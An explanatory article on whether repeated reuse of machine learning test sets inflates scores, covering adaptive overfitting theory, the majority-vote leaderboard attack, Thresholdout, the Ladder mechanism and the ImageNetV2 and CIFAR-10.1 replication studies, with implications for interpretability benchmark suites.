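# Does test-set reuse mislead? Evidence from machine learning benchmarks and what it implies for interpretability suites

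## What does it mean to overfit a test set by reusing it?

A machine learning benchmark consists of a fixed set of examples with known answers and a rule for scoring methods on them. Its makers divide the examples into a training set, which developers may use however they like, and a test set, which is used to rank what they have built. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

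Someone who refines a classifier many times, guided by repeated tests on the same data, can end up "training on the testing data". Richard Duda and Peter Hart used this phrase in 1973 for a mistake less obvious than the well-known one of "testing on the training data". They remarked that it often escapes notice until somebody obtains new test samples. Both also worked on a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers, which Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs had digitised in 1959 with a scanner they designed. Woody Bledsoe, at Sandia Labs, trained a recogniser on 40 of those writers and tested it on the other 10, perhaps the first use of a train-test split according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

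A *test item* is one example on which researchers score a method, such as a photograph or a prompt to a language model. A *task* is a set of items that pose the same kind of problem, such as naming a person's profession from a short biography. The *population score* is the score a method would get on unlimited fresh items from the source that produced the test set. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers use the test score as an estimate. A *holdout* is data that developers keep out of training and use only to make this estimate.

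A test score is a good substitute for accuracy on new data when the method does not depend on the test items. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares estimating accuracy this way to estimating a population's average height from a random sample. With n items, the standard deviation of an accuracy score is at most √(0.25/n), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 items, one point for 2,500 and five points for 100. This holds only if the method and the test items are independent, and reusing the test set breaks that condition.

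### One researcher and one test set

Suppose a researcher tests her method on 100 biographies and it names 72 professions correctly. Its population score, meaning its accuracy on unlimited fresh biographies, is also 72%. She changes a threshold, runs the test again, gets 75 and keeps the change. The new version's population score is still 72%, because the three extra correct answers come from peculiarities of these 100 biographies, but she has no way of knowing that. She builds each later change on the last version she kept. After thirty rounds, the test score is 81% and the population score is 74%.

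Two of the nine points she gained are real progress. The other seven are *adaptive overfitting*, the amount by which a test score exceeds the population score because researchers chose or changed methods in response to earlier scores on that test set. Each round of scores brought a little information about the 100 biographies into her design, even though she did not cheat and her method never trained on them.

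Test-set reuse is adaptive when an experimenter sees the scores of earlier models before designing the next. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with designing all the models before touching the test set, then evaluating them together. Even the non-adaptive experimenter overestimates performance if she reports only her highest score, since the winning model probably had some luck. *Selection inflation* is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's population score. The adaptive experimenter's best score is inflated in the same way, and she also builds new models on top of earlier lucky ones. The amount of overfitting to expect therefore depends on more than the number of evaluations. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) emphasises that it also depends on how the analyst uses the scores.

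Textbooks recommend tuning on a separate validation set, and Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advise keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis ends. In practice, popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists widely used code that tunes and reports on the same items. One case is the official example for PyTorch, a popular programming library. The code scores the network on ImageNet's validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Researchers commonly report their ImageNet results on those same images.

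Even a researcher who uses the test set only once, at the very end, cannot entirely avoid the effects of reuse. She has usually started from published methods, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that the people who published them presumably evaluated many models on the same test set and reported only the best. Her single evaluation is therefore one more step in a long sequence of adaptive evaluations by a whole community.

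### Splitting a drop in score into three parts

One way to look for adaptive overfitting is to build a second test set by the same recipe as the first and score the old methods on it. If the scores fall, the obvious suspect is reuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, carried out this exercise for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They first worked out what a fall in score can consist of. Their formula uses error rates; in terms of accuracy, where higher is better, it reads:

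old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + chance error

- The *adaptivity gap* is the old test score minus the population score for the old source of items.
- The *distribution gap* is the population score for the old source minus the population score for the new source. It arises when the new test set samples a somewhat different population from the old one.
- The *chance error* is the population score for the new source minus the score on the new test set. It reflects which items happened to land in the new sample.

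The equation always holds because the intermediate quantities cancel when we add the three parts. It doesn't tell us how large each part is, because we don't observe the two population scores. The invented figures below show two methods with the same observed scores.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the old test set | 92% | 92% |
| Population score, old source | 92% | 84% |
| Population score, new source | 82.5% | 82.5% |
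| Score on the new test set | 82% | 82% |
| Adaptivity gap | 0 points | 8 points |
| Distribution gap | 9.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Chance error | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Total drop | 10 points | 10 points |

Method A loses ten points without any adaptive overfitting, perhaps because the people who assembled the new test set accepted blurrier photographs. It would still score 92% on fresh photographs from the old source, so its old score was accurate for that source. Method B's old score was too high even for the old source, and a fresh sample from there would have shown this. Someone who has only the old and new test scores cannot tell the two methods apart.

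Recht and colleagues therefore compared many methods from a decade of research. Later methods had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so if reuse caused the drops in accuracy, their gains over earlier methods should shrink on the new one. The gains did not shrink, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the distribution gap. The drops were 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

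Another approach removes the distribution gap. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, shuffles one pool of test items and divides it into a *public and private split*, so both parts sample the same population if the shuffle is sound. Developers see their scores on the public part while they work, and the private part decides the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues estimated the adaptivity gap as the difference between the two scores.

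The size of the test set affects how to read these quantities. The adaptivity gap, as Recht and colleagues define it, includes chance variation in the old sample as well as any effect of reuse, so even a method that nobody ever tuned would have a small gap, positive or negative. With the 10,000 images of the new ImageNet test set, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way, so chance cannot explain a ten-point drop. With 100 items, the interval can extend about ten points either way, and chance might explain all of a drop that size.

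The vocabulary also varies between papers. Recht and colleagues call the chance error of the new sample the "generalization gap", a term other writers use for the difference between training and population scores. According to the blog post *train test split* (2025), Recht uses the terms statistical, adaptive and contextual overfitting, which correspond roughly to chance error, the adaptivity gap and the distribution gap. Fregonara and colleagues measure an "adaptive overfitting gap" that doesn't involve a population score. They pick one version of a model by its test score and another by its validation score, then subtract the second version's test accuracy from the first's. Their figures are related to Recht's but not interchangeable with them.

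### Faults that resemble adaptive overfitting

Roelofs and colleagues note that machine learning researchers use "overfitting" for almost any unwelcome drop in performance. Three other problems are easy to confuse with adaptive overfitting.

The most familiar kind of overfitting is to the training set. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with two students preparing for an exam. Ellie memorises the answers to past papers, while Irene has a poor memory but picks up patterns. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100% to Irene's 90%, but if the questions are new, Ellie may freeze while Irene may still get 90%. A network with enough parameters can likewise memorise the label of every training example. The holdout is there to reveal this, and does so reliably if it is untouched. Adaptive overfitting is harder to detect because it corrupts the holdout. The researcher with the 100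 biographies would see a rising test score and no warning sign.

*Contamination* means that test items, or near copies of them, were present in the training data. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of evaluation failures across machine learning, Liao, Taori and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-100, a 100-category relative of CIFAR-10. Ten per cent of its test images had duplicates in the training set, and removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. Contamination can inflate even the first score recorded on a test set, before any reuse. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues trained networks directly on the test items, and every network reached 100% on both image benchmarks in their study. Reuse reveals much less about the test set to developers, often only one number per evaluation. But contamination would also show up in the adaptivity gap in the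 decomposition above, because it too raises the old test score above the population score. Distinguishing the two requires searching the training data for copies of the test items.

A metric may also measure the wrong thing. Liao and colleagues cite cases in which BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation, ranks translations differently from human judges. They describe a similar fault in test data. Classifiers meant to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays relied on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition and which were visible in most of the positive training images. Testing on more X-rays from the same source would still have produced a high score. The population score itself is misleading in such cases, so neither using new items nor reusing the old ones less would help. Evidence that reuse does little harm therefore has no bearing on whether a metric is valid.

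### From image benchmarks to interpretability suites

The same questions arise in mechanistic interpretability, a younger field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines the field's aim as understanding how neural networks reach their outputs well enough to predict their behaviour or to serve other practical goals, such as controlling them. Researchers start from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions, each meant to correspond to one concept. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the activations to detect a concept named in advance. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and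 connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

To compare such methods, researchers have assembled *interpretability suites*, fixed collections of tasks, models and metrics. The user of a suite chooses many *settings*, such as which layer to read, how sparse to make an SAE, where to put a threshold and how many features to remove. She can adjust any of them after seeing a score, as the researcher with the biographies did. The favourable evidence on test-set reuse comes largely from image benchmarks with thousands of test items and from competitions with at least a thousand submissions. Interpretability suites have few tasks, sometimes very small test sets, and few participating teams, so it is unclear whether that evidence should reassure the people who use them.

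## How far can reuse mislead in theory?

A researcher who fixes all her methods in advance can evaluate an enormous number of them reliably on a large test set. But if she adapts her methods to earlier scores, a thousand evaluations can make random guessing look like a working method.

### Methods fixed in advance

Suppose a researcher writes down k methods and then scores all of them on the same n test items. The score of any one method is an average of n independent results, each right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value, which here is the population score:

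P( |test score − population score| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

She needs a guarantee that covers all k methods at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two facts:

P( at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Let δ be the risk of failure that she will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2ε²n = ln(2k/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst error among the k scores is at most

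ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 methods and a 5% risk, 2k/δ is 40,000 and its natural logarithm is 10.6. The table gives the resulting bound for three test-set sizes, with one method and a million methods for comparison.

| Methods fixed in advance | 50,000 items | 1,000 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 4.3 points | 19.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 7.3 points | 32.6 points |
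| 1,000,000 | 1.3 points | 9.4 points | 41.8 points |

Going from a thousand methods to a million adds only 6.9 to the logarithm, so the bound increases only slightly. The number of test items matters far more. With 50 items, the bound is already 19 points for a single method, before any reuse.

The guarantee holds for every method on the list, so it also holds for the one that scores highest. It therefore limits selection inflation. With 1,000 items and 1,000 methods, the top method's score exceeds its population score by at most 7.3 points in 95% of cases.

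### Where the proof breaks down

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a method chosen without regard to the test items. Hardt (2015) points out in *The reusable holdout* that a competition team's model loses this independence as soon as the team changes it in response to a holdout score.

The union bound fails too, because the list of k methods is no longer fixed. With other samples of 100 biographies, the researcher who tuned her threshold would have seen different scores and tried different methods, and a fair count has to include those methods too. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe this as an implicit multiple comparisons problem, which the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the "garden of forking paths".

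*Patterns, predictions, and actions* repairs the proof by making that count. On n items, an accuracy score can take n + 1 values, from none correct to all correct. If the researcher follows a fixed rule for reacting to scores, her first method leads to at most n + 1 possible second methods, each of those leads to at most n + 1 possible third methods, and so on. With 100 items and three rounds, she could test any of 1 + 101 + 10,201 = 10,303 methods, although she tests only three. Over k rounds, there are at most (n + 1)^k possible methods.

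This tree depends on her rule and not on the sample, so the earlier argument still works if it covers every method in the tree. But (n + 1)^k then replaces k inside the logarithm, so the logarithm grows in proportion to k and the bound becomes a multiple of √(k·ln(n + 1)/n). For 1,000 adaptive evaluations on 50,000 items, the bound is about 33 points, no better than for 1,000 methods fixed in advance and tested on only 50 items. For the same number of adaptive evaluations on 1,000 items, the bound exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

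A weak guarantee might only mean that the proof is loose. To show that adaptive reuse can do this much harm, someone has to give an example of a strategy that does.

### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt describe such a strategy for a competition in which each item has two possible answers. The attacker never looks at the items:

1. She makes k lists of answers, choosing every answer by tossing a coin.
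2. She submits each list and notes its score.
3. She throws away the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each item she takes the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submits the result.

With 1,000 test items and 1,000 random lists, the lists' scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Roughly 500 lists score above 50% and are kept, and their average score is about 51.3%. On any given item, about 256 of those 500 lists should have the right answer, compared with 250 by pure chance. The number of correct votes varies around 256 with a standard deviation of about 11, so by a normal approximation the majority vote scores about 71%.

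The population score is still 50%, because each list's answer to a fresh item is a coin toss, and so is their vote. The attacker has produced about 21 points of adaptive overfitting by adapting only once, in the final submission. The bound for methods fixed in advance covers the 1,000 random lists, so none of them is likely to be off by more than 7.3 points.

The gain grows as √(k/n). Random scores on n items scatter by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so each surviving list has an advantage of that order on every item. With about k/2 lists voting, the right answer's expected lead is proportional to k/√n, while the random variation in the vote count grows only as √k. The ratio of lead to variation is therefore proportional to √(k/n). While this ratio is small, the majority vote's accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to it. The gain therefore doubles with four times as many submissions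 and halves with four times as many items.

The attack comes within a logarithmic factor of the upper bound from the tree argument, so that bound is close to the true worst case. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* gives √(k/n) as the exact order of the worst case for problems with two possible answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares selective voting to ensembling, a good-faith practice in which developers combine the predictions of several models that did well.

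Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The final submission scored far above chance on the leaderboard and close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker did not need to know which labels were public. Coarser rounding would not have protected the leaderboard much. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but the proof holds even when scores are rounded to the nearest 1/√n, about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

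These results describe the worst case, not what ordinary researchers should expect. The upper bound covers every possible strategy, including ones that nobody would follow, and the attack proves only that one very harmful strategy exists. The attacker ignores the content of the items and uses the scores only to recover the hidden answers. A researcher who changes her method usually has a reason to expect an improvement on any data of that kind, and she would have made many of the same changes after seeing somewhat different scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* remarks that popular benchmarks would quickly become useless if the worst case were typical. After 1,000 adaptive evaluations on 1,000 items, a researcher's score may still be accurate, but she no longer has the guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality.

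### Thresholdout, a holdout that survives reuse

One remedy is to restrict what each evaluation reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout. She may do as she likes with the training data, but she can reach the holdout only by submitting queries. A query asks for the average of some quantity over the population, such as the accuracy of a classifier. The organiser sets a threshold, for example one percentage point, and a budget. For each query the algorithm goes through these steps:

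1. If the budget is used up, it refuses to answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the average on the training data and the average on the holdout, and compares the gap between them with the threshold plus some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If the gap is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average plus fresh random noise, and takes one unit off the budget.

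When the training and holdout averages agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout, since she could have computed the training average herself. When they disagree, she has overfitted the training data and needs a correction, which the algorithm gives her with noise added. The noise matters because the majority-vote attack adds up many tiny advantages, each of which depends on the results on a few individual items.

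The proof rests on *differential privacy*, a concept from research on confidential data. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if replacing any single item in the dataset S, to give S′, changes the probability of every set of outputs O by at most a factor of e^ε:

P( M(S) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(S′) ∈ O )

This property still holds after any further processing, so if the analyst sees the holdout only through private answers, whatever she builds from those answers is private too. Dwork and colleagues prove that for any query she chooses this way, the average on n holdout items differs from the population average by more than ε with probability at most 6·exp(−ε²n). This bound is almost as strong as Hoeffding's inequality, even though she chose the query after seeing earlier answers.

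Noise makes the algorithm's answers less accurate, most of all on small test sets. One item changes an accuracy score by 1/n, which is a hundredth of a point with 10,000 items and two points with 50, so the algorithm must add far more noise to hide one item among 50. The inequality is also weaker for small test sets. It is uninformative when 6·exp(−ε²n) is greater than 1, which happens for errors ε below about 1.3 points with 10,000 items and below 19 points with 50.

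Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on synthetic data, with 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. Each item had 10,000 numerical attributes and one of two labels, assigned at random, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, and kept only those whose correlation in the holdout had the same sign and was large enough. The analyst then combined the strongest of them into a simple classifier and scored it on the same holdout.

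With 500 attributes, the ordinary holdout reported an accuracy of over 63%. The standard deviation over 100 repetitions was less than half a percentage point, so the result was not due to one lucky run. The analyst followed a common recipe for choosing variables, which doesn't look like an attack, but she used the holdout both to choose the attributes and to judge the result. As in the majority vote, the classifier combined hundreds of small chance effects.

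Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, prevented this overfitting. Its answers could still be off by up to four points, because it returns the training average whenever the gap between the training and holdout averages is smaller than that. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues set the threshold and tolerance below the values their proof requires and used a different kind of noise. The experiment is therefore evidence that the algorithm can work in practice, on a problem designed to show the danger of reuse, but it does not test the guarantee.

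### How many evaluations a holdout can support

For a fixed accuracy, an ordinary holdout supports a number of adaptive evaluations proportional to n, because the attack's formula is √(k/n). According to Dwork and colleagues, adding suitable noise to every answer raises this number to roughly n². Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the analyst overfits the training data on fewer than about n² of them.

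That proviso is serious. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok object that an analyst who explores freely may propose many bad hypotheses, each of which uses up budget. A large neural network that memorises its training items would also use up budget, because its training accuracy is close to 100% and the gap between training and holdout accuracy would exceed the threshold at almost every evaluation. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest revealing only whether a hypothesis passes a test on the holdout. An analyst who stops after a few passes can then try exponentially many false hypotheses, because she learns very little from a long run of failures.

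| Use of the holdout | Evaluations supported as n grows |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, methods fixed in advance | Exponential in n |
| Exact scores, adaptive methods | Proportional to n |
| Noisy scores, adaptive methods | About n² |
| Thresholdout | Exponential in n, of which about n² may overfit the training data |
| Pass or fail only | Exponential in n, until a few hypotheses pass |

The table gives rates of growth and leaves out constants and logarithms, so it doesn't imply that 50 items support 2,500 noisy evaluations. It does show that doubling the number of holdout items roughly doubles the number of adaptive evaluations that exact scores allow, and roughly quadruples the number that noisy scores allow.

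In principle, an algorithm can give accurate answers to far more than n² arbitrary queries. Dwork and colleagues describe one that handles nearly exponentially many, but its running time grows with the number of possible items. For items with d yes-or-no attributes, that number is 2^d, so the algorithm would take far too long to run with even a few hundred attributes.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that this slowness is unavoidable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen queries of this kind. The simple method of adding noise already reaches that limit, so an efficient algorithm that must answer every query can improve on it only by smaller factors.

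These hardness results assume an adversary even less realistic than the majority-vote attacker. Dwork and colleagues note that this adversary knows the true distribution of the data and picks queries to make the algorithm fail. A researcher who knew the true distribution would not need a test set. The results rule out a universal safeguard, but they don't establish how much error a real researcher should expect.

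### The Ladder mechanism

The hardness results apply to an algorithm that must answer every query accurately. A leaderboard only has to display the score of the best method so far, which is easier. Blum and Hardt use this fact in a rule they call the Ladder. When a new submission arrives, the organiser compares its error rate on the test set with the displayed one. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the display does not change, and the participant learns only that she has not clearly improved on it.

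With a step of five percentage points, the displayed error can fall at most about 20 times from 100% to zero, however many submissions participants make. Between drops, participants learn almost nothing from the leaderboard that they could adapt to. Most submissions get the same response, so the tree of possible methods loses most of its branches.

Blum and Hardt measure success by the *leaderboard error*, the largest difference at any time between the displayed error rate and the population error rate of the best method submitted so far. For a well-chosen step they prove that, with high probability,

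leaderboard error ≤ constant × ( ln(kn)/n )^(1/3)

The cube root comes from a trade-off in choosing the step size. A large step hides real improvements up to its own size, but a small step permits more updates, each of which leaks information about the test set. The bound is smallest when these two sources of error are about equal.

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, as it did for methods fixed in advance. For 1,000 submissions, 50,000 items and a step of three points, Blum and Hardt's inequality bounds the displayed figure's error at about 9.5 points with 95% confidence, compared with 33 points from the tree argument for exact scores. With 1,000 items, the bound is about 36 points even with the best choice of step, and with 50 items there is no useful bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln(k)/n),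 even if participants fix all their methods in advance. They left the gap between this square-root bound and the cube root in their own inequality as an open problem.

The Ladder did much better against the majority-vote attack than these guarantees suggest. Each time a random list sets a new record, the next record becomes harder to reach, so the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of k. In the simulated competition with 4,000 public labels, the Ladder's displayed score strayed no further than expected for the highest-scoring of k random lists. This held even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only the lists that had set a record.

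The version in that simulation sets its step automatically. It publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. This amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because the usual theory of such tests assumes that the submissions do not depend on the test items.

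They then replayed a real Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, which had 1,785 submissions from 200 teams and a public leaderboard scored on 3,600 items. The Ladder produced nearly the same rankings as Kaggle had. A few neighbouring places in the top ten were swapped, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting is low, but it doesn't measure how much protection the Ladder gives. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary contests may show little overfitting because analysts who consult the test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are already, in effect, following the Ladder's rule.

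## Did years of reuse spoil the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets?

When Recht and colleagues began their replication, researchers had been tuning classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost ten years. Reuse seemed more likely to have spoiled CIFAR-10, because the dataset is small enough that experiments on it take little compute, and more people had probably tuned on it.

### How the new test sets were built

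CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Paid students picked out images that clearly showed one of ten classes, such as cats or trucks, and the dataset's creators checked their choices. Many suitable pictures remained in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could draw new test images from it.

They traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search word and kept the 25 most common words for each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. The mix of words matters because some are quite specific. The most common one for aeroplanes, for example, is "stealth bomber". One team member took the student's role, studied the existing images for each word and selected about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions. Another took the researcher's role and rejected unclear images. They sampled 2,000 of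 the remaining images in the original proportions of search words and removed any that nearly duplicated a CIFAR-10 image. They ran no classifier on the new set, CIFAR-10.1, until it was complete, so no model's mistakes could influence which images they chose.

For ImageNet, the team replicated the validation set of 50,000 images, because most papers tune and report results on it. Nearly all the original images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the team searched there for pictures from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release. They added a second year for classes that had too few images, and collected 208,145 candidates in total.

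Many of the candidate images were blurred or irrelevant. ImageNet's makers had filtered their candidates using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the replication used the same method. Each worker saw a class name and a grid of 48 images, and ticked the images that contained the object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also included original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new images.

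To match the two sets, the team then sorted each class's rated validation images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. With 1,000 classes, this gave 10,000 images. The team then inspected every picture and replaced faulty ones, which took 33 rounds. This review raised a standard network's accuracy by about four points, so it cannot have caused the drop they later found.

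To test how much the matching rule mattered, they built two other versions of the new set, ImageNetV2, from the same candidate images. The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
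| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from one pool, yet average accuracy is 14 points lower on the hardest than on the easiest. The accuracies of the convolutional networks in the study also span about 14 points, excluding the landmark 2012 network AlexNet and two small networks designed to match it. The headline ImageNet results use MatchedFrequency, the version meant to resemble the original most closely.

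### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, from methods that preceded deep networks to the best available in 2018. A few examples show how the drops, 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for the convolutional networks on ImageNet, varied from model to model:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
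|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| Random features, smallest version | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| PNASNet, large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
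| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

No model moved more than four places on CIFAR-10 or more than five on ImageNet. The top four ImageNet models changed places among themselves, but their new scores were within about a tenth of a point of one another. Straight lines describe the relation between old and new accuracy well:

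CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes run from 1.63 to 1.76 and from 1.07 to 1.19.

### Why the slope matters

On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one. Fitting the old test items would have lowered this slope. Suppose an early model scores 80% on the old test set and a later one scores 90%. If half of that gain came from fitting the old test items, the later model should lead by only about five points on new items, a slope of 0.5. If the whole gain were spurious, the slope would be zero.

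A slope of 1.69 nevertheless overstates the case, because a harder test set costs a weak classifier more percentage points than one that is nearly always right. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over all images gives

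accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Applying the inverse of Φ puts accuracy on the *probit* scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale and the slope is exactly one. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" offers this model only as an illustration, but the probit scale fit its ImageNet results better than plain percentages when the weakest methods were included.

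On the probit scale, the weakest and strongest CIFAR-10 models in the table are 1.18 units apart on the old test set and 1.23 on the new one, a ratio of 1.04. Most of the excess over one in the CIFAR-10 accuracy ratio therefore comes from the ceiling at 100%. AlexNet and PNASNet are 0.79 units apart on the old ImageNet test set and 0.74 on the new one, a ratio of 0.94. This need not mean overfitting, since new images of more varied difficulty would also lower the ratio. On either scale, later models kept nearly all of their lead over earlier ones or increased it, which is hard to reconcile with adaptive overfitting that grew year by year.

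### Could every model be overfitted by the same amount?

If reuse had inflated every old score by eight points, the new scores would lie on a line with slope one, eight points below the old ones, and the rankings would stay the same. A harder new test set that lowered every model's score by eight points would produce the same pattern. Reuse could inflate all scores equally if developers adapted to the test set early on and everyone later inherited their choices, for example by starting from the same training recipe. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that comparing old and new scores across models cannot rule this out.

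One of their follow-up experiments tested more directly whether network designs had come to suit the particular images in the original CIFAR-10 test set. They moved those images into the training data and held out 10,000 former training images instead, repeating this with five different groups. A network designed around the old test images should do worse on images that had never served as a test set. A VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out groups, against 93.6% on the original test set and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Two other networks also did about as well on the held-out groups as on the original test set.

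They tried the same on ImageNet with one network, ResNet-50, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses. It scored about 92.6% on every held-out group, 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The evidence covers only four networks, and the training images are not entirely untouched, because developers also choose settings that give high accuracy on them. Even so, shared overfitting of eight points would probably have shown up.

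Other checks on CIFAR-10 count against reuse as the main cause. The team searched for better settings of a VGG network on CIFAR-10.1, varying the learning rate and two controls against overfitting to the training set. The best combination raised accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%, so the old settings suited the new images nearly as well as any the team tried. The team also found that about 8% of the original test images nearly duplicated training images, but this would add only about 0.6 points to the score of a model with 93% accuracy.

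It is less clear what makes the CIFAR-10.1 images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets and were slightly more accurate on the new ones. Networks trained to tell old images from new were right at most 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised a VGG network's accuracy on the other half by at most 0.5 percentage points. The distribution gap remains the leading explanation for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, largely because the evidence did not support the alternatives.

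### How noisy ratings made ImageNetV2 harder

For ImageNet, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a more specific explanation, tracing most of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time. These match the rigged coins on the ten recorded flips, but they will land heads only about half the time on later flips.

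A selection frequency based on about ten workers is noisy in the same way. The Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, whereas the ImageNet validation images had already passed a filter. If seven of ten workers select a picture from each source, the Flickr picture's score is more likely to be high by chance, and it would probably fall if more workers rated the picture. Matching images by a noisy rating therefore produces something close to selection inflation.

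Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which favours higher values, in ImageNet. With n workers per image, matching produces the mixture

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

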